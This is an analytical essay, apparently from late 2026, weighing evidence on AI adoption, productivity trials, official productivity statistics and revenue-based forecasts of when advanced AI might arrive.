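The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations have to change how they work before they can benefit much. Factory owners gained little when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they rearranged their buildings and production lines and trained workers for the new system.

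Narayanan and Kapoor also question the comparison with personal computers. They note that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, according to the survey's early figures, but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Counting users gives the same weight to someone who occasionally drafts an email with AI as to someone who has rebuilt a whole department's work around it.

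AI has reached most occupations, but there are few tasks for which most workers use it. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but the share reaches half in only 40% of occupations. For more than 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it, but the share reaches half for less than 3% of tasks.

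The Census figures also show slow growth in AI use among firms. If the share of firms using AI keeps rising by 4 or 5 percentage points a year from about 20%, it will take six or seven years to reach half. It may take less time, because adoption of a successful technology often speeds up before it levels off. But even when half of firms use AI, many of them would use it only for minor tasks.

Spending is harder to reconcile with the view that deep use must spread slowly. Customers that pay Anthropic millions of dollars a year are using AI for more than occasional tasks, and their number doubled within about two months in early 2026. Businesses also switch to new models within months of their release. Some of this speed is possible because programmers can add an agent to their existing tools and check its work with automated tests, so they have less to reorganize than the factory owners did.

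However, these heavy users are a small minority. Fried quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who counts 300 million businesses outside China that together spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software. Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September 2026 equaled about 2.4% of that spending, and fewer than 12,000 customers supplied three-quarters of the revenue.

The evidence therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor about most organizations, but not about how fast the leading ones can adopt AI. Their argument would be weakened further if heavy spending spread quickly to firms with little programming work, where adoption requires larger changes to how people work. Customer counts by industry would help test this, but Anthropic's published totals don't separate software companies from other customers.

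## Experiments and official statistics on output

A company that keeps paying for AI presumably expects to get more done with it. The most direct way to test that expectation is to randomly assign each person's tasks to have AI allowed or forbidden.

### Randomized trials with programmers

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers calculated:

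change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers took 19% longer with AI, so a task that would have taken an hour took about 71 minutes. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted a reduction of almost 40%.

The mistaken belief matters more for interpreting revenue than the slowdown does, because customers who make the same mistake will keep paying.

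Earlier field studies found that AI raised programmers' output by 14 to 51%, but they measured output in lines of code, commits or pull requests (proposed changes to a project). These measures can rise without more work getting done, because AI may write longer code and programmers may split a job into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it.

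However, the trial covered only 16 developers, all working on code they knew well. Their projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. AI could easily have helped more with unfamiliar code or a new project.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February (METR 2026).

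| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR also considers the estimates unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

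Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. With AI, seven of them take 1 hour 50 minutes and three take half an hour, so AI saves 28% of the time. If the developer keeps the three tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving is only 8%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem, since one participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* about holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI.

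Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble recording their time, because they often worked on something else while they waited. Time per task is therefore a poor measure for heavy users of agents, who spend the most money on them.

Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's own estimates. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how much AI had helped them. At the median, they reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for a minor dataset. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

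Counts of code also need discounting as a measure of output. Anthropic reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher there could get done, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Becker and colleagues' point about longer code makes that assumption doubtful, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

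### A natural experiment with a better model

In June 2026, a US export control order cut off all customers' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption to test whether a better model makes programmers more productive. Most affected users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding test.

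Hua compared the share of pull requests merged within seven days for 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised this share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied 1,208 developers who switched to a newer model during five other upgrades, and their share changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Developers who switched had 2.4% more pull requests merged per week than those who didn't (−4.9% to +10.2%).

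The acceptance rate had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already got 92.7% of their pull requests accepted within a week, so even a perfect model could have added only about 7 points. In a sample that Hua checked, 95% of the pull requests were accepted by the person who wrote them, usually without anyone else's approval. A better model might have let developers take on harder changes or spend less time on each one, but the acceptance rate wouldn't show either improvement.

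Both groups used Claude throughout, so the study also can't show whether coding agents are useful. But Hua found no clear sign that developers finished more work after an upgrade, which is a reason not to treat customers' quick moves to new models as proof that they get more done.

### Trials in office work

The main trials of AI in office work tested writing tools and assistants, which do much less on their own than agents. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and reports, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. But the tasks were self-contained and took less than an hour, so the results may not apply to work that depends on colleagues or on knowledge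 of the company.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial in real offices, with 7,137 employees at 66 companies. A random group got Microsoft's Copilot assistant in their email, meeting and writing programs. In the second half of the six-month trial, those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email. They also worked less outside normal hours, but the researchers found no change in the number or kind of tasks they did.

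At $60 an hour, saving two hours a week is worth about $520 a month, many times the price of a typical subscription. But the employer may get none of that benefit if employees use the time to finish work earlier. A company could have good reason to pay for a tool its staff like even if the company's output stays the same.

### What executives report

Most executives had noticed no effect from AI on their firms' productivity by the end of 2025. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. People Matters, a human resources publication, reports that 89% of the firms surveyed saw no effect on labor productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% saw no effect on employment.

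More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, through 0.8% more output and 0.7% fewer employees.

The timing of this survey limits what it can show about agents. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* collected answers between November 2025 and January 2026, before most office workers had tried an agent and before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Executives may also miss small gains, since a 1% improvement is hard to notice in a firm whose sales vary by 5% from year to year for other reasons.

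A later survey of 734 US executives found a similar gap between use and results (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). Most companies had adopted AI only superficially, mainly by buying subscriptions. The researchers think productivity gains are slow to appear partly because companies take time to turn them into higher sales.

An average of this kind can hide large gains at a few firms. The economist Jason Furman, a former White House adviser, told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai that perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to get substantial gains. He said most haven't seriously started, and in others productivity has fallen because employees are spending time learning to use AI. Anthropic's revenue is similarly concentrated, but nobody has shown that the firms that spend the most also gain the most.

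### The claim that 95% of pilots failed

*The GenAI Divide* made the widely repeated claim in the summer of 2025 that 95% of companies' AI pilots earned no return. The report is by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) of NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for AI agents. They interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

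The 5% success figure covers AI tools built for a specific business task. About 60% of organizations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into use successfully. About a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded. The other 95% includes the 80% of organizations that never ran a pilot.

The definition of success was also demanding. Users or executives had to report a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that saved time could still count as a failure if nobody had measured the benefit. General chatbots such as ChatGPT did much better, with about 40% of organizations putting them into use. Employees at more than 90% of the companies used personal AI tools for work, often without the company's knowledge, and the 5% would not include any gains from that use.

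The sample is too small and unusual to give a precise figure. Five percent of 52 organizations is two or three, and leaders who attend industry conferences don't represent companies in general. NANDA also had an interest in the conclusion, because the report recommends the kind of agents the project supports. The results suggest that few companies had made custom AI tools pay off by early 2025, but they don't show that 95% of pilots failed. They also came too early to cover most of the agents companies pay for now.

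### US productivity figures

Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in US businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That was up from 1.4% the quarter before, a preliminary figure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

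Quarterly rates are volatile, so growth over a full year is a better guide. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts productivity growth from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1%. Annual growth a quarter earlier was 2.2%, so the apparent surge hardly affected the annual rate. Productivity also rose 2.1% in 2025 as a whole, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, a reprint of the official release.

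*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research center CSIS, puts average US productivity growth at 2.4% a year since 2022, up from 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019.

AI companies' revenue gives a rough idea of how much of the faster growth AI could explain. US businesses outside farming produce roughly $23 trillion a year, so growth of 2.1% instead of 1.3% is worth about $180 billion. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue rose by about $13.6 billion in 2025. Even if that increase had come entirely from US customers, each additional dollar they spent would have had to produce about $13 of extra output for AI to explain the whole difference. Counting free use and other companies' AI tools would lower that ratio, but it would still be implausibly high.

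In the third quarter of 2026, the two developers' annualized revenue was roughly $90 billion higher than a year earlier. If each extra dollar had produced about $2 of output, much less than was needed in 2025, and nothing else had changed, productivity growth should have been well above its 2025 rate. Instead, it stayed at that rate. Something else may have slowed growth at the same time, or the benefits of AI may take longer to arrive.

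### Competing explanations for faster productivity growth

Productivity can rise without new technology. Economists often separate the sources of growth like this:

labor productivity growth = growth in total factor productivity + *α* × growth in capital per hour

Capital means buildings, machines and software, and *α* is the share of income that goes to their owners. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of growth that more capital or labor can't explain, so economists look at it for signs of better technology.

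CSIS reports that labor productivity rose by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but total factor productivity (TFP) rose by only 0.07% on a San Francisco Fed measure that adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, concludes in Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026) that businesses are getting more out of capital they already had, by running factories longer and filling more hotel rooms. But his examples also include busier servers and AI chips, so demand for AI may explain some of the heavier use.

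CSIS instead attributes the rise in output per worker to companies letting their workforces shrink after keeping more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, in the hope that demand would recover. A firm with 100 employees but enough work for 95 can let five go and raise output per worker by about 5% without any new technology. Industries that had kept the most surplus workers later cut hours the most, while none of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries cut hours or became more productive. However, the industry productivity data ended in 2024, before agents were widely used.

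Other comparisons of industries show a weak link between AI adoption and productivity growth. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explained little of the national pickup. EIG also found a positive relationship but couldn't rule out chance. Tedeschi found that the industries that now use the most AI were already improving faster before the pandemic, which is a reason for caution about both results.

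The information sector, which includes software companies, is the most promising place to look for AI's effect on output. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, which is consistent with the heavy use of coding agents. But the sector's figures may also include AI developers' own sales, which *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) describes as a noticeable part of the software industry's output. A developer that sells billions of dollars of tokens with a few thousand employees raises the sector's productivity even if its customers gain nothing.

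Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that AI's effect on national productivity is small so far and that most of the pickup in productivity growth began before generative AI spread. The timing supports their conclusion, because growth improved in 2023, and at the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic together had a revenue run rate of only about $2 billion.

Some economists are more optimistic. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, argued in March 2026 that newly revised national data had begun to show gains from AI. Furman agrees, but told Yicai that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He puts average productivity growth over the period at 2.1% a year, or about 14% in total, so AI would account for less than a twentieth of the increase.

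An effect that small is compatible with very different views of AI's future. ICLE's *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* describes a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise total factor productivity by less than 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. The productivity figures are far too noisy to distinguish a gain that small from zero, or from the early stage of a much larger one.

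The employment evidence is mixed as well. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment in those occupations showed no clear decline. AI may not be the only cause, since a study led by Morgan Frank, cited in *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026), found that hiring for exposed entry-level jobs had begun to weaken before ChatGPT's release. A fall in hiring also wouldn't by itself show that AI had raised output, because companies may cut jobs when they expect AI to do the work later.

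### Why revenue differs from economic value

Revenue can understate the value of AI because many people would pay more than they are charged. Economists call the difference consumer surplus. If someone values ChatGPT at $70 a month and pays $20, the surplus is $50. A free user's entire benefit is surplus.

*What is Generative AI Worth?* estimates this by asking representative samples of US adults how much money they would need to give up all AI chatbots for a month. The answers give the following totals:

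| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median amount per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Adult users | 98 million | 115 million |
| Total surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The total is the average amount times the number of users times 12. The 2025 figure is more than six times what OpenAI and Anthropic earned worldwide that year, so on this estimate users kept most of the benefit.

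A small number of people who put a very high value on AI account for most of the estimated surplus. If every user valued it at the median of $11.40, the 2026 surplus would be only about $16 billion. In slides by Collis, an economist who works on such estimates, 44% of users would give up AI for a month for $1, while 12% would refuse $400. People may also find a month without AI more disruptive than a permanent switch to other tools, which would make their answers too high.

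Revenue can also overstate value. Firms may buy AI to experiment, to keep up with competitors or to prepare for better models, and may pay for years before they benefit. Some of those purchases will turn out to be mistakes.

Sales to businesses don't raise gross domestic product (GDP) one for one, because the products sold are intermediate inputs, which the buyers use up in making something else. GDP adds up each firm's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. If a bank buys $100 of Claude, that $100 counts toward Anthropic's sales but is subtracted from the bank's sales in calculating its value added.

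| Effect on the bank | Anthropic's value added | Bank's value added | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change in sales | +$100 | −$100 | $0 |
| Sales rise by $100 | +$100 | $0 | +$100 |
| Sales rise by $300 | +$100 | +$200 | +$300 |

When a bank buys Claude, the change in GDP depends on how much more the bank sells, not on how much it pays Anthropic. If the bank uses Claude to do the same work with fewer people, GDP rises only when the workers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere. A consumer's subscription counts toward GDP because it is a final purchase, while free chatbots add nothing directly, however useful they are.

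Official statistics can't easily isolate AI's contribution to output. The US national accounts have no line for AI, and businesses often get it free or as part of another product, according to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026). Both researchers work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the accounts. In their main model, industries that used more AI became more productive after 2021, but the result was weaker when they assumed a different start date for AI's effect.

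AI's clearest contribution to GDP so far has come from construction and equipment. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, a commentary by economists, estimates that AI-related investment added about one percentage point to US growth by early 2026, before subtracting imported equipment. Companies are spending this money on data centers, chips and software in the hope of future sales, so the spending is weak evidence of whether customers have become more productive.

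### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why a useful technology can at first seem to lower productivity. Training staff and reorganizing work are investments that take working hours, but statistics mostly don't count the results as output. Measured productivity therefore falls below its true level early on and rises above it later, producing a J-shaped curve.

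For example, a company with 100 employees might sell $10 million of services a year, or $100,000 per employee. It assigns 10 employees to rebuild its procedures around AI, and sales fall to $9 million. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although the company has created new procedures worth perhaps $1 million. A year later, all 100 employees are back at their usual jobs and sales reach $11.5 million. Productivity is 15% higher than at the start, but some of that gain is a return on the earlier investment, which never appeared in the statistics.

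For a whole economy, the error is roughly:

true growth − measured growth = (*i* × growth in hidden investment) − (*s* × growth in the hidden stock)

Here *i* is hidden investment as a share of output, and *s* is the share of output produced by earlier hidden investment. If hidden investment is 2% of output and grows by 50% a year, while the stock from earlier hidden investment supplies 1% of output and grows by 40%, statistics understate annual productivity growth by 0.6 percentage points. If hidden investment is later still 2% of output but grows by only 5% a year, while the stock supplies 4% of output and grows by 15%, statistics overstate growth by 0.5 points.

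The idea has some historical support. Highfill and Samuels note that the economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and that economists took about 13 years to agree that computers had made a large contribution. World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* describes evidence that manufacturers' productivity dips after they adopt a new technology and then rises at the firms that persist. Furman applies the same idea to firms where AI has so far lowered productivity.

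The J-curve can be used to explain away almost any disappointing result if its supporters don't say when the gains should arrive. Researchers can still test its predictions that companies will put a lot of effort into reorganizing, that those that do so will eventually outperform similar companies that don't, and that the gains will arrive within a reasonable time. It would count against the theory if firms that rebuilt their work around AI in 2024 and 2025 still had no advantage by about 2030. The theory would also be a poor explanation for weak gains if firms had never made the hidden investments.

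There is little evidence so far that firms are making the investments that would produce a J-curve. Baslandze and colleagues found that adoption mostly meant buying subscriptions and that the typical firm had added little capital. Training and new procedures wouldn't necessarily show up as capital, but a firm that has only handed out chatbot accounts hasn't made a large investment that could raise its output later. CSIS adds that total hours were still rising in the early years of the personal computer, whereas recent productivity gains have come from slower growth in hours. National productivity growth is also above its old average, but it should be low in the early part of a J-curve unless something else is raising it.

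Brynjolfsson has bet the economist Robert Gordon that US productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029 (*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*). Furman puts the average so far at 2.1%, so Brynjolfsson would win if growth averaged about 1.2% a year from now on, which could happen even if AI contributed almost nothing. Following individual firms before and after they adopt AI would be a better test of the J-curve, but no US dataset yet links a firm's use of AI to its prices, employment and output, as Money and Banking points out.

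## Revenue forecasts and forecasts made from revenue

Brynjolfsson and Gordon won't settle their bet for several years, but some forecasts of AI companies' revenue can already be checked. The results show how much the growth surprised people who follow AI closely. Some forecasters also use revenue to predict when AI will be able to do most of the work that people do.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

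AI Digest (2025), a website about AI progress, ran a survey from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. It asked people to forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, and the best scores on five benchmarks by then. The 421 respondents were unusually bullish about AI. Epoch AI reports that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

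Even so, their median revenue forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The last column of the table shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
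| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

Revenue has no upper limit, while most of these scores can't go above 100%, so there was more room to underestimate revenue. Dividing the predicted rise by the actual rise gives a fairer comparison. By this measure, the revenue forecast was still the least accurate, at 44% of the actual rise, but Cybench was close at 57%. Respondents predicted 74% of the rise on OSWorld and between 94% and 127% on the other three benchmarks.

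The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement guessed far too low, and people who answered after it guessed somewhat too high.

Part of the error in the revenue forecast came from old data. The figures that AI Digest gave respondents added up to $4.7 billion because OpenAI's dated from August 2024. The total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. Actual growth was about 4.8-fold, so the old starting figure and the underestimate of growth each account for roughly half of the error. Epoch AI attributes more of the error to underestimated growth, because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or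 triple. Tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

Respondents could also have confused annualized revenue with revenue for the whole year. OpenAI and Anthropic together recognized about $17.7 billion in 2025, suspiciously close to the median forecast. But of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualized revenue and only two clearly meant full-year revenue. The other 22 explanations were too vague to classify.

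A similar question on a forecasting website, Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025), was open for eight days in February 2025. The median of the combined forecast was $18.2 billion, and its middle half ran from $13.8 billion to $26.2 billion. The outcome was above that range, which should happen one time in four even when forecasts are well calibrated. Only nine people took part, so the result adds little to the survey.

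*AI 2027*, the best-known aggressive forecast, did better on revenue. It is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, report that OpenAI reached about $20 billion in annualized revenue, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. Most of their other numbers were too high. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Across all their quantitative predictions, they estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%.

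Revenue therefore grew faster than these forecasters expected, even where capability grew more slowly than they had forecast. That is hard to explain if revenue simply follows benchmark scores. Either the benchmarks didn't measure improvements that customers cared about, or customers spent more for reasons other than capability.

### Forecasts for 2026

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey but predicted revenue of only about $17 billion. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes being somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, the opposite of what people usually expect from AI forecasters.

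Cotra's median forecast for the same three companies is $110 billion in December 2026, with a 60% chance of a figure between $60 billion and $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had already reached about $131 billion by the end of October. Cotra calls the forecast a roughly fivefold increase, but $110 billion is 3.6 times the $30.5 billion the post gives for December 2025.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened by October. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that in the summer. The revenue forecast in *AI 2027* was slightly low for 2025, but its September 2026 figure of $38 billion for the leading company was about half of Anthropic's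 actual run rate.

Todd's own errors were in the opposite direction. In or after August 2025, Todd predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. But Todd's median forecast for frontier AI revenue, $225 billion by the end of the year, will probably be too high. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 31% a month in November and December to reach it, and OpenAI's was reportedly flat in November. Other developers' sales would close only a little of the gap.

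Revenue is not always harder to predict than benchmark scores. Cotra and the survey respondents did worse on revenue in 2025, while Todd did much worse on mathematics in 2026. The more consistent mistake was expecting growth to slow soon. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether AI's recent faster progress would last, so many forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new.

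The companies' own forecasts were no better. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $900B Valuation Bid Makes More Sense Now* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told developers that the company had planned for 10-fold annual growth and got 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. The 80-fold figure is an annualized rate, since revenue about tripled during the quarter and four triplings make an 81-fold increase. OpenAI overestimated later in the year, finishing November about 20% below its internal expectations.

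### Extending revenue to the size of the world economy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do almost everything people can do. A simple way to guess its date is to extend AI companies' revenue until it is as large as the world economy. If revenue grows *g*-fold every year, the wait is:

years = ln(target revenue / current revenue) / ln *g*

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the group behind *AI 2027*, starts with about $20 billion of frontier AI revenue growing 4.1-fold a year. The target is $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy:

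ln($100 trillion / $20 billion) / ln 4.1 = 8.52 / 1.41 ≈ 6.0 years

Counting from December 2025, that leads to the end of 2031. The group treats the calculation as weak evidence. Every earlier technology industry that grew this fast eventually leveled off, though AI could be an exception because it might in principle do any kind of work.

The answer depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting figure. The table starts from the combined run rate of $131 billion at the end of October 2026.

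| Growth per year | Years to $100 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 4.7 | mid-2031 |
| 3-fold | 6.0 | late 2032 |
| 2-fold | 9.6 | mid-2036 |
| 1.5-fold | 16.4 | early 2043 |

Counting both companies' revenue gross would raise the total to about $151 billion but bring the first date forward by only five weeks. Accounting disputes that matter a lot to investors therefore have little effect on this kind of forecast.

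In August 2026, You and Bye did a similar calculation. If the industry's revenue tripled every year, it would grow from $100 billion to the size of the world economy in about six years. They call this very naive and don't offer it as a forecast. They use it to argue that by about 2032, either growth will have slowed a lot or AI will have transformed the economy. On the same trend, the top developers would match the largest technology companies within one or two years.

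The target is also rough, because the world economy's $100 trillion is value added, not sales. AI could transform the economy while its developers earn much less than that, if competition keeps prices low.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's post, said in advance what would change his mind about when advanced AI will arrive. Growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence that it is closer, and twofold or less that it is further away. By the end of October the combined run rate had already grown 4.4-fold, which by his test is evidence for an earlier arrival.

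### Larsen's argument from Anthropic's growth

Thomas Larsen, another author of *AI 2027*, made a more aggressive version of the argument in early 2026. It can be written as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown about 10-fold a year for three years, to about $10 billion at the end of 2025, and may keep growing at that rate.
2. When AGI arrives, the leading AI company will have annual revenue between $100 billion and $10 trillion.
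3. So AGI will arrive between the end of 2026, when Anthropic would reach $100 billion, and the end of 2028, when it would reach $10 trillion.

Larsen uses "AGI" to mean that AI research would slow down more if companies lost their AI systems than if they lost their human researchers.

The first premise is accurate about the past. Willison quotes Anthropic's February 2026 statement that its run rate had grown more than 10-fold in each of the past three years, and the company's accounts broadly agree. In the second quarter of 2026, growth was still faster than 10-fold a year. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion by the end of October, so it could come close to $100 billion on schedule.

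Larsen doubts that the trend will last, and the limited growth of computing power is a good reason to share that doubt. If a developer's computing power triples in a year, it must earn more than three times as much from each unit to increase its revenue 10-fold. Anthropic has done this once, going from $0.68 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the second half of 2025 to $2.10 in the second quarter of 2026. Part of such a gain can come from moving computers from research to paying customers, but only until there are no research computers left to move. After that, a company has to charge more, find cheaper ways to run its models or buy computing power faster.

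The second premise gives a revenue range of $100 billion to $10 trillion for when AGI arrives. Larsen thought AGI was unlikely in 2026, so revenue below $100 billion when it arrives is also unlikely. A single company with $10 trillion in revenue would be earning about a tenth of world output, and the whole AI industry might be earning half or more. It is hard to see how AI could do that while still lacking some major human skill.

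But this makes the upper part of the argument nearly circular. If a company can earn $10 trillion only by building AGI, then predicting $10 trillion already assumes AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is 20 years away will reply that the trend must break before revenue gets that high. The lower part doesn't have this problem, because a company can earn close to $100 billion without AGI.

Larsen's supporters answer that the trend is still evidence about speed, because each year it continues rules out another date when skeptics might have expected it to break. This is a fair reply, but it supports watching revenue closely over the next two years rather than expecting AGI by 2028.

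### Greenblatt's and Erdil's more cautious versions

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, chose a more modest target in 2025, the point at which AI accounts for 20% of US gross domestic product, or about $6 trillion. Greenblatt assumed that AI adds ten times as much to GDP as its developers earn, because customers keep most of the benefit. US revenue of $600 billion would then be enough. Starting from about $10 billion of US revenue in 2025 and tripling every year:

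ln($600 billion / $10 billion) / ln 3 ≈ 3.7 years

This gives a date in the first half of 2029. If AI adds only three to five times its revenue, the date is about a year later. Greenblatt thought growth would probably slow, and gave about a 35% chance that it would stay at least exponential until that point and that revenue would pass $600 billion before 2030.

The assumption about GDP is the weakest part, since AI's measured effect on productivity is still small. The growth assumption has so far been too low. If revenue tripled from about $20 billion worldwide in 2025, it would reach $60 billion in 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic are on track for $85 billion to $90 billion based on their reported run rates.

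Greenblatt was responding to the AI researcher Ege Erdil, whose own extrapolation from revenue gave a much later date. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. Erdil uses the dot-com boom and bust of around 2000 to warn against extending a trend without knowing what drives it. The choice of company also matters, since extrapolating the revenue of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, gives a different date from extrapolating OpenAI's.

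Erdil and Greenblatt disagree about whether the technology will keep improving fast enough to open new markets more than they disagree about the revenue data, and past revenue can't settle whether it will.

### Three reasons to distrust the extrapolations

Growth nearly always slows as companies get bigger. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cites data from the investment firm ICONIQ showing that the percentage growth rate of fast-growing software companies tends to fall by a third to a half each time their revenue doubles.

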